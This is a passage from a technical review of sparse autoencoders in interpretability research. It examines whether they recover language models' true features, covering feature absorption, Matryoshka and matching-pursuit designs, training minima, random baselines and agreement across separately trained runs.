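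Peng and colleagues therefore assume that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent. If "labrador" never exceeded "dog", a negative t would add no error even with a hard limit. If the two always had equal values, full absorption would also give zero error, with fewer active latents. Nobody has established how the strengths of parents and children compare in language models, so it is unclear how closely real hierarchies meet this assumption.

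Theorem 3 also requires the correct k and enough latents for whole families. TopK autoencoders with the wrong k or too few latents can still absorb features, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK autoencoders trained on Llama 3.2 1B. Neither theory accounts for the limits of a one-step encoder.

### Designs that put the general feature first

Some newer autoencoders are designed to keep parent latents active. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and groups them into nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary uses only the first few latents, the next adds more, and each must reconstruct the activation on its own. The dictionary sizes can be fixed before training or drawn at random for every batch.

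Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction error. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for feature zero. If that latent is inactive whenever feature one is present, the dictionary misses both features on 5% of inputs, which adds 0.10 to its expected squared error. If the latent stays active, the dictionary misses only feature one, which adds 0.05.

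The nested loss also selects a value of t. With the parent's atom fixed and only the parent's latent available, the squared error on an input containing the child is

x₂²‖w₂ − t w₁‖² = x₂²(1 − 2t cos θ + t²),

where θ is now the angle between the true directions. The error is lowest at t = cos θ, which makes the child's atom perpendicular to the parent's. If "dog" points along (1, 0) and "labrador" along (0.6, 0.8), the loss prefers the labrador atom (0, 1). It recovers the true direction only if the network stores parent and child at right angles.

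The parent's atom may also shift. When a small dictionary has no latent for feature one, its best atom for feature zero is the hedged f0 + 0.2 f1, according to the earlier calculation. The larger dictionaries pull the atom back towards f0, so the result depends on how much weight each size receives.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead. It uses matching pursuit, which selects the atom with the largest inner product, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats this on the remainder. Each remainder is perpendicular to the atom just used. If "dog" has the value 1 and "labrador" has the value 0.5, the directions above give the activation (1.3, 0.4). The first step selects "dog" with the value 1.3 and leaves (0, 0.4). In the second step, the true labrador atom would leave a squared error of 0.058, whereas the atom (0, 1) would leave none. Two steps of matching pursuit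 thus favor the same perpendicular child as the Matryoshka loss.

Absorption can still occur with matching pursuit. If a parent feature and a perpendicular child feature always have equal values when both are active, an atom along their sum reconstructs those inputs in one step. The search would select that atom before the parent's.

Both designs therefore choose one of several dictionaries that fit the same hierarchy, and the choice cannot be confirmed from the data. It may still be useful, because Matryoshka latents matched the true features best in the synthetic benchmark described earlier. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

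## Whether training reaches the true features

Even when the true dictionary has the lowest possible loss, gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where no small step lowers the loss.

An autoencoder's loss can't be convex (bowl-shaped), which would guarantee that every local minimum is global, because the order of the latents doesn't matter. Suppose one solution has the atoms e1 and e2, and another has them in reverse order, with encoder weights to match. Both reconstruct the inputs e1 and e2 exactly. Halfway between the two solutions, both latents have the atom (½, ½) and the encoder weights (½, ½), so the decoder returns (½, ½) for either input. The reconstruction loss is therefore zero at both solutions but positive halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex function.

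### Where gradient descent can stop

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed this landscape for autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights but no offsets. Like Cui and colleagues, they keep only the part of the loss that comes from inputs with one active feature,

Σ M_d ‖w_d − D σ(W_enc w_d)‖²,

where the sum runs over all features, w_d is the direction of feature d, and M_d is the probability that only feature d is active times its mean squared value. If 1 − S is at most 1/n, this approximation is off by at most n²(1 − S)²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. At 1 − S = 1/n the bound equals C, which the average error can't exceed anyway. The approximation is therefore informative only when inputs contain far fewer than one active feature on average.

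If we fix which features activate which latents, each latent is a linear function of the encoder weights, and the reconstruction multiplies encoder weights by decoder weights. The approximate loss is then biconvex, meaning that it is convex in the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed and in the decoder weights when the encoder is fixed. A biconvex function need not be convex in both together. For example, (1 − ab)² is convex in a and in b separately, but its gradient is zero at a = b = 0, where it equals 1 rather than its minimum of 0.

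Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, e1 and e2, that are equally common and never occur together. Latent one has the encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½), so it reconstructs either feature as (½, ½). Latent two is dead, meaning it is never active. Changing latent one's atom wouldn't help, because (½, ½) is already the average of e1 and e2. Changing its encoder weights would only lengthen or shorten the reconstruction, which wouldn't help either because the errors are perpendicular to it. Latent two contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its gradient is zero.

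At such a point, which they call a partial minimum, changing only the encoder (within the same region) or only the decoder can't lower the loss, though changing both might. Their theorem on spurious minima applies to arrangements where every feature activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to several features. It shows that each such arrangement has a partial minimum with positive loss if some encoder can produce it.

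The proof checks only one component of the encoder's gradient, and the theorem is false as stated. Suppose e1 is three times as common as e2, and latent one responds to them with strengths a and b. Its best atom is proportional to (3a, b), while its best responses are proportional to the atom's entries. Both conditions can hold only if a or b is zero, so no partial minimum has a latent that responds to both features. A latent that responds to two features can still be stationary in other cases, such as when the features have positive interference.

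In the example with unequal frequencies, training would turn the mixed latent into a pure latent for e1, but e2 would still be missing because latent two stays dead. Dead latents therefore prevent recovery more reliably than mixed ones. Bricken and colleagues had already introduced resampling, which gives dead latents new weights that point towards poorly reconstructed inputs. Tang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and resampling after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss. This is evidence that dead latents hold training back, but not that the revived latents found true features.

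Another of their theorems links this landscape to absorption. Suppose one latent responds to every breed of dog. If its response weakens relative to its threshold, it first stops responding to the breed that activated it least, and an additional latent can represent that breed alone. The theorem proves that an encoder can produce this arrangement, but not that training tends to produce it, or even that the loss has a minimum there. The L1 arguments of Chanin and colleagues and of Dorrell explain more because they show when absorption lowers the loss.

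### Fixing some directions in advance

Tang and colleagues propose using known features to reduce the number of wrong solutions. Their method, feature anchoring, pairs each known feature with one latent and adds a penalty on the squared distance from the feature's direction to that latent's encoder weights and to its atom.

The test used synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with 10 features active on average. The autoencoders had 16,000 latents. A feature counted as recovered if its similarity to some latent's encoder direction exceeded 0.95. The score excluded the 100 anchored features.

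| Autoencoder | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |

The gains from anchoring are small compared with the effect of k. Without anchors, a TopK autoencoder recovered 86.7% of features at k = 128 and all of them at k = 32, which is closer to the true number of active features. For ReLU, anchoring raised the average best similarity from 0.205 to 0.246, though the best of 16,000 random directions would already reach about 0.15. In a separate test with 800 features, anchoring reportedly raised ReLU's recovery from 0% to 100%, but the reported average best similarity was 0.436, which is impossible if every feature passed the 0.95 threshold.

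One test used image embeddings from the model CLIP and treated the average embedding of each ImageNet category as a true feature. With 30 anchors, the share of these features that a TopK autoencoder recovered rose from 0% to 24%. This result may overstate how well anchoring works, because the averages all contain whatever is common to every image, so an atom tied to one category can also resemble others. For language models, anchoring also requires reliable examples of the features that researchers are trying to discover.

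### Identifying an unknown number of features

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* contains a positive result: a simplified training rule that provably finds the true features. It comes with a uniqueness theorem, which makes four main assumptions about the data:

- Each activation contains at most s features, where s stays fixed as the number of features n grows.
- The average value of a feature when it is active does not approach zero.
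- Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n.
- The cosine between any two feature directions approaches zero.

The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With 100,000 features, 1/√n is about 0.3%, whereas "dog" occurs in 100% of the inputs that contain "labrador". The theorem therefore does not apply to hierarchies of features or to most strongly correlated features.

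A rough calculation shows where 1/√n comes from. In the average of all activations that contain feature i, that feature appears at its full average strength, while each other feature has a weight of at most about ρ, the largest co-occurrence share. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the other features, up to n of them, add a combined length of at most about ρ√n. The average points along feature i only if ρ√n is small, meaning ρ is well below 1/√n. In a simulation with 256 features, where 1/√n is 1/16, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/16.

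The theorem doesn't require knowing the number of true features, n, in advance. If another dictionary of any size reproduces the same data and meets the same conditions, we can sort its atoms into separate groups, one for each true feature, so that a positive combination of the atoms in each group points almost exactly along that feature. The dictionary may therefore use several atoms for one feature, but it can't have fewer atoms than there are features. If it has exactly n atoms, they match the true features except for order and scale.

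### A training rule that provably finds them

The recovery theorem also assumes that the feature directions are random, with normally distributed entries, and that all features are about equally common. Every latent starts with random encoder weights of length one and has the same fixed negative bias. At each step, the rule sums all the activations, each weighted by how strongly the latent responds to it. It then moves the latent's weights towards this sum and rescales them to length one.

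Because of the negative bias, a latent that starts closer to feature i than to any other responds mainly to inputs that contain feature i. The weighted sum therefore leans towards feature i, which makes the latent even more selective after the next step. Under the theorem's conditions, with high probability, every feature has a latent whose cosine similarity with it is close to 1 after a fixed number of steps.

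The bias determines the share p of inputs on which a latent is active. This share must be far above 1/n and far below both n_p/n and a power of n that depends on how much the feature values vary. With 384 features in 100 dimensions and three equally strong features per input, the limits are about 0.3% and 1.9%. Each feature is active on 0.8% of inputs, so a latent should be active about as often as its feature or somewhat more often.

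The required width is much less realistic. It is roughly

n · (1/p)^(1/h²),

where h is a value that a feature reaches on a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it. For three equally strong features per input, 1/h² is 3. With p = 1%, the theorem then asks for about 400 million latents to recover 384 features, while the simulations needed no more than about three latents per feature.

The theorem needs so many latents because, for every feature, some latent must by chance start much closer to that feature than to any other. The proof also makes the decoder's output vanishingly small, so that the latents don't affect each other. In ordinary training, a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the reconstruction error, which leaves the other latents to learn the rest. This doesn't happen in the proof, because its training rule depends on the activations, not the reconstruction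 error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that minimising that error leads to the true features.

### Adapting the biases in practice

The practical algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, does use the reconstruction error. It divides the latents into groups, each with a target for how often its latents should be active, and repeats these steps:

1. Scale each activation in a batch to length one, and update everything except the biases to reduce the reconstruction error.
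2. Record how often each latent is active and the largest value it reaches before the activation function.
3. Every 50 updates, lower the bias of each latent that is active more often than its target, by a fixed fraction of its largest recorded value.
4. At the same time, raise the bias of each latent that is active on fewer than one in a million inputs, by a fixed fraction of its group's average largest value. Keep every bias between −1 and 0.

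By default, the algorithm uses ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. In a simulation where half of the features were rarer than the rest, the algorithm with a single group missed many of the rare features once they were less than 30% as common as the others. With several groups, it still found a good share of them when they were less than 10% as common.

The proof uses a constant bias and a single group, so it doesn't cover any of the adaptation. The practical version also uses JumpReLU, a standard optimiser and learned output scales. The theorem makes it plausible that controlling how often latents are active helps them specialise, but it doesn't guarantee the practical algorithm's results.

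*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* tests the algorithm on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 66,000 latents at each of three layers and 100 million tokens of computer code or Wikipedia text. With the same share of latents active, its reconstruction error was about equal to TopK's and lower than that of an L1 autoencoder or a version with one group. The number of groups made little difference as long as there were at least ten and the highest target was high enough. Separate runs agreed with each other more than TopK runs did, but less than L1 runs in three of four comparisons. These comparisons used at most 0.3% of the latents (about 200), selected for their strong or distinctive activations. The experiments did not measure recovery of the true features.

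### Good reconstruction without recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured both feature recovery and reconstruction on synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if an atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. To assess reconstruction, they used explained variance, which is 0 for always predicting the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

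When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK autoencoder recovered 3, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none, yet all three explained about 67% of the variance. When the features' frequencies ranged over more than four orders of magnitude, all four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

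In the unequal case, part of the gap arises because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can miss most features without losing most of the variance. This explanation doesn't apply when all features are equally common.

A better explanation is that 20 atoms chosen from 3,200 can approximate almost any vector in 100 dimensions. The best of 3,200 random atoms typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given vector, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the squared length. If each of 20 such steps removes the same share of what is left, less than a tenth remains. A random dictionary with a good search could therefore explain over 90% of the variance, more than the trained autoencoders did.

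Good reconstruction is stronger evidence that training found the true features when a wrong dictionary of the same width and sparsity would explain much less of the variance. By the same estimate, a random dictionary would explain only about half of the variance in the earlier test by Nelson and colleagues, far less than their best autoencoders did.

TopK's success also shows that the data with equally common features contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Their results don't show whether the other autoencoders got stuck during training or whether a wrong dictionary had a lower loss. Training those autoencoders from the true dictionary would help distinguish these explanations.

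### More realistic synthetic data

The standard data set in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features are far more common than others, and their occurrences are correlated. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which siblings are never active together. The recommended width is only 4,096 latents, to imitate the shortage in autoencoders for language models.

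The best latents, from Matryoshka autoencoders, detected their features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so superposition had left most of the information linearly readable. But the autoencoders were too narrow to represent every feature, so their lower F1 score doesn't reflect training failure alone.

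Reconstruction can improve while recovery of the true features gets worse, most clearly in autoencoders that choose latents by matching pursuit. As the number of dimensions fell from 1,536 to 256 and the same features were packed closer together, these autoencoders explained more of the variance, but their atoms matched the true features less well. Random atoms would show the same pattern, because in fewer dimensions it is easier to find an atom close to any given vector. Matching pursuit's more thorough search apparently improved the fit by using accidental overlaps between features.

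Reconstruction and recovery don't always diverge. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four kinds of autoencoder on the same benchmark and measured the average cosine between true features and their closest atoms:

| Autoencoder, k = 20 | Explained variance | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

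Here the designs rank in the same order by reconstruction and by recovery. Matryoshka comes last, although it came first in the benchmark's own experiments. Differences in training settings or in the recovery measure may explain the reversal, so neither ranking can be assumed to reflect the designs themselves.

### Random baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on real activations with versions whose weights were partly random. One version kept its random atoms throughout training. In another, training could adjust the atoms, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A third kept its random encoder weights and learned only the thresholds and the decoder.

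The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active per input. Probing uses the single best latent for each property, and chance is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
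|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The version whose atoms stayed near their random starting values also scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They do not claim that trained autoencoders have learned nothing.

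The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The most successful baseline is also only partly random. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction learned in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore align far more closely with a true feature than a random direction would. Its encoder weights can also learn to detect that feature, and probing and auto-interpretability depend only on when a latent is active. The baseline with a fixed random encoder is thus a better control for those two metrics. It did worse on both, but its probing score was still well above chance, probably because a search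 through 73,728 random latents is likely to find one that correlates with almost any property.

In an audit of the benchmarks, Chanin adds a control at the other extreme. This is an artificial autoencoder for the *SynthSAEBench* data that has the first 4,096 true features as its atoms and returns their exact values. A metric that ranks it below a trained autoencoder is measuring something other than recovery.

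## Whether separately trained autoencoders agree

Researchers can't build such a control for a language model because they don't know its true features. But they can train an autoencoder several times on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights, and compare the results. If the learned features consistently differ between runs, that is evidence against recovery, although matching features wouldn't prove that the autoencoders had found the true ones.

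### How researchers measure agreement

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so a comparison starts by pairing the atoms of the two dictionaries. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Another method, which needs less computation, pairs each atom with the most similar atom in the other dictionary, even if several atoms get the same match. In practice the two methods give nearly the same matches.

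Four measures are common:

- Mean similarity is the average cosine over all pairs.
- Shared latents are the percentage of pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. A strict version also pairs the encoder weights, and requires both pairings to choose the same partner and both cosines to pass.
- Support overlap, as before, is the share of active latents that two runs have in common.
- Code difference is the distance between the two reordered codes, relative to their average length.

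The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. Pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, and the mean similarity of the atoms was 0.45. But only 2.2% of latents counted as shared under the strict definition.

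Many researchers also ignore the sign of the cosine, which can hide a complete disagreement. Each atom in the reversed triangle dictionary described earlier points opposite to a true atom, so the dictionary's absolute cosine similarity to the true one is 1. But on an input with one active feature, the two dictionaries activate different latents, so their support overlap is 0.

### Why one study found 30% and another 0.80

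*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and found that only 42% of latents were shared under the strict definition. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%.

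They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each of the others, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Some latents therefore recur reliably, while others hardly ever do.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should routinely report it. Their TopK autoencoders, also trained on Pythia-160M, had a mean similarity of 0.80. This mean can differ from the percentage of latents that were shared. For example, if half of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the mean would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass the 0.7 threshold.

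The metric probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall mean was below 0.72. Their autoencoders were twice as wide as those of Song and colleagues, and they found that agreement fell as width or k increased. The two groups also used different layers. Song and colleagues chose the training settings with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is achievable with careful tuning but not typical. Training length would narrow the gap, since longer training increased agreement and Song and colleagues used only 500 million tokens.

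Latents that activate more often also tend to be more similar across runs. In Paulo and Belrose's TopK runs, latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51, while those active more than 26,700 times per million reached 0.96. A wider autoencoder usually adds rare latents, which lowers the average similarity even if the common ones remain stable. However, some frequently active latents appeared in only one run.

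Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent across runs than the standard L1 autoencoder, which had many rarely active latents, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) supports Paulo and Belrose's result with a larger test on GPT-2. With about 62 active latents, 81% of the L1 autoencoder's latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% for TopK with k = 64. However, the L1 autoencoder explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

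Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to explain TopK's consistency. Their argument requires an encoder that recovers every k-sparse code exactly from its decoded output. By the rank argument given earlier, a one-step encoder can't do this when k is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions, so the theorem doesn't account for the 0.80.

In their synthetic data, with 80 true features and 160 latents, the learned dictionaries had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. The comparison with the true features uses the best 80 latents, whereas the comparison between runs also includes the 80 spare ones. If the useful latents agreed at 0.95 between runs, an average similarity of 0.59 among the spares would produce the overall 0.77. Low agreement can therefore come from spare latents even when a run has found nearly every true feature.

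### What happens to the unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they estimated how often a similar atom (cosine of at least 0.7) appeared in the other runs. About 10% of latents were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5% of runs.

The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction. Stable latents were active about 2.4 times as often, so the experimenters removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones when comparing their effects. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

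More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at around 8% by 10 billion tokens.

Taken together, however, the unstable atoms occupied a similar lower-dimensional subspace in every run. Identifiability theory predicts this when many features lie in a small subspace, because the spark condition fails there. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. The test shows that crowding within a subspace is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

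In a control experiment, autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, yet many of their latents still received high auto-interpretability scores. How often latents recurred across separately trained autoencoders therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, but whether they had plausible descriptions did not.

### Forcing runs to agree

One way to increase agreement is to restrict the atoms' positions. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights. To keep the calculation manageable, it averages over 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the activations. A relaxed version lets each atom deviate slightly from its average.

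On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised mean similarity between runs from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, and explained almost the same share of the variance. But a constraint can increase agreement without bringing the atoms closer to the true features. If every run used the same fixed list of random atoms, for example, the runs would agree perfectly even though none of the atoms were learned from the model.

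Restricting atoms to averages of activations can also exclude the true features. Suppose there are three perpendicular features and every input contains exactly two of them, each with value 1. The activations are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). No average of these points lies along a single feature, because every average has at least two non-zero entries. An archetypal autoencoder without offsets would therefore miss all three features. It could still reconstruct every input exactly by using the three activations as atoms, and every run could find this same solution.

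Two details of the method may also contribute to the agreement. The published code starts atom i at cluster centre i, so runs that use the same centres start with the same dictionary. The learned atoms are also more alike, with about 17% of their total squared length along one common direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK. The highest cosine between two atoms rose from 0.73 to 0.97, which makes it harder to tell from an activation which of the two was active.

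Fel and colleagues do have evidence beyond agreement. They made collages of four objects and checked whether some latent could detect each object. Accuracy on DINOv2 rose from 0.81 with TopK to 0.94 with their method. The improvement is real, but the scores make both methods look better than they are. In the data sets with 20 kinds of object, a latent that was never active would already score 0.80 if the objects were equally common and the four in each collage were different.

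### A definition that includes the codes

Nelson and colleagues define agreement for the whole autoencoder. Two runs with unlimited data are nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the latents, with sign changes where needed, brings the dictionaries within ε_D of each other and the codes within ε_z on almost every input. The definition doesn't set a maximum for ε_D or ε_z, so it guarantees close agreement only when both are small.

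The codes need a separate condition because even identical dictionaries can produce different codes. The proof uses atoms like these in a plane:

e1 = (1, 0), e2 = (0, 1), d3 = (0.894, 0.447) and d4 = (0.447, 0.894).

The activation (1, 1) equals both e1 + e2 and 0.745·d3 + 0.745·d4. Two encoders that share a dictionary containing these four atoms can therefore each reconstruct the activation exactly with two latents, yet have no active latent in common. In the general theorem, all the dictionary's atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and two sets of k atoms can each represent every point in it. The theorem doesn't show how often trained dictionaries have this problem.

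Restricted isometry would exclude such ambiguities, but checking it for every possible support is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues require it only for unions of two supports that occur in the data. This approximate version is enough to compare runs on those data, because combinations that never occur can't cause disagreement.

To estimate how well a dictionary meets the condition, they take a set S of 2k atoms and calculate

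R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λ_i − 1)²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1 and R is zero. For atoms of length one, R is also the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the others in the set, averaged over the atoms. Instead of going through all pairs of supports, they choose the 2k latents with the largest values before sparsification, which are likely to interfere. A single random vector per set then gives an estimate cheap enough to use as a training penalty.

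For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, R should be about 79/768, or 0.10. Nelson and colleagues measured 0.18 for TopK on Pythia-160M and 0.11 after adding the penalty, which is close to the random value. A low R is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the isometry condition holds, because R is an average and the condition depends on the worst case. In a set of 80 atoms, one pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds only 0.025 to R but raises the isometry constant δ to at least 0.99. At δ = 1, two codes could be indistinguishable.

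### When two runs must agree

The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues is that two runs must nearly agree if both reconstruct every activation accurately and both satisfy the approximate isometry condition. The theorem also requires that, for every atom, two observed supports share that atom and no other, and that the code values within each support vary in all k directions.

The proof follows the classical argument about intersecting planes, using run B's dictionary as the alternative to run A's. It needs k sufficiently different activations that all have one support in run A and all have one support in run B, so that the atoms in the two supports span nearly the same subspace. Intersecting such subspaces matches individual atoms between the runs, and the isometry condition then prevents the codes from differing much.

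While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the group found that their original assumption about varied values was too weak. It guaranteed k different activations with the same support in run A but not in run B. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. Lean has checked the matching of the atoms and the resulting error bounds, but not the step that derives the k activations from the distribution of the data.

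The theorem's bounds shrink to zero with the reconstruction error, but they hold only if that error is already very small. For k = 40 and δ = 0.75, roughly the δ expected for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the largest error on any activation must be below about 0.001 times ζ, a number that measures how varied the k codes are and can't exceed the length of a code. With 4,096 latents, the value that the proof guarantees for ζ is less than 10^−3,900 times the maximum code length, because the proof allows run B to scatter the activations over every possible support. On Pythia, the typical error was about 0.4 times the length of an activation. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these autoencoders, although it does identify what should help runs agree.

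### Results on Pythia and DINOv2

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a TopK autoencoder, adding them one at a time. They first allowed negative code values, then added the penalty on R, then replaced the encoder with the five-step version described earlier. All the autoencoders had 4,096 latents and k = 40.

| Model and autoencoder | Squared error | Mean atom similarity | Support overlap | Code difference |
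|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-160M, signed codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia-160M, with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M, with five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2, signed codes | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2, with penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
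| DINOv2, with five steps | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

On Pythia, two TopK runs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input, even though their dictionaries had a mean similarity of 0.81. With signed codes, they shared about 31. But signed codes also slightly increased the reconstruction error, so the better agreement isn't evidence that the model's features take negative values. On synthetic data whose true codes did have negative values, allowing signs improved both reconstruction and agreement.

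The penalty improved support overlap on DINOv2 but reduced it on Pythia. It did make the Pythia dictionaries easier to use consistently, since with matching pursuit in place of the encoders, overlap was 0.472 with the penalty and 0.398 without it. On both models, however, matching pursuit always gave less overlap than the autoencoders' own encoders, whereas it gave more in most of the synthetic results. Some of the agreement between ordinary runs may therefore come from their using the same simple type of encoder, as several codes may represent the same activations about equally well.

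The five-step encoder reconstructed best on both models and had the lowest support overlap. On Pythia, however, its code difference was much lower than TopK's, so many of the latents on which its runs disagreed may have had small values.

These results don't contradict the theorem, because none of the autoencoders comes near the required accuracy. They show that reconstruction can improve moderately without separate runs agreeing more. Nelson and colleagues suspect that runs get stuck at different solutions, which better optimisation could help with, but also mention that the autoencoders may be too small for the data. If they are too small, several dictionaries might approximate the activations equally well, and even perfect optimisation wouldn't determine which one a run finds.

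Anyone designing an autoencoder should therefore measure agreement separately instead of inferring it from reconstruction error. Combining runs may also help. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the atoms that recurred most often across runs, then trained these dictionaries briefly. They explained nearly as much variance as ordinary autoencoders and contained far fewer unstable latents.

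### Which claims need replication

If a latent is one of the model's own concepts, another training run should find it too, so this claim needs replication. So does any explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of particular latents. A convincing description of a latent is not enough to support either claim. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it was active. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

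Claims that a model lacks a feature are even less secure. A researcher with only the second run might have concluded that the model had no feature for those country names. For the same reason, finding no latent for deception in one autoencoder is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent deception.

Replication should use independent starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that the public Gemma Scope autoencoders all started from the same seed, which may make them look more alike. The autoencoders compared by Ghosh and colleagues may also have shared starting weights. In two of their three published examples, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely with independent starts. The strict match rate they report, 29% between autoencoders trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens, may therefore overestimate the rate for independent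 runs.

Comparing the latents' activations on the same inputs also helps, since latents with similar decoder directions can activate differently. Replication still can't rule out errors that recur in every run, such as absorption.

Latents can be useful for prediction even if separately trained autoencoders don't agree on them. If a classifier uses latents to detect spam, the relevant test is its accuracy on new messages, not whether another autoencoder would learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues found that probing with a single latent worked about as well after 5 million tokens as after 500 million, even though very few latents were shared. When the classifier could use five latents, even the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues came within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones.

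Steering can be judged in the same way if the claim is only that adding a certain vector changes the model's output. Song and colleagues object that steering and similar applications assume well-defined features. We need that assumption to claim that the vector works because it is the model's concept of, say, honesty, but not to test the vector's effects directly.

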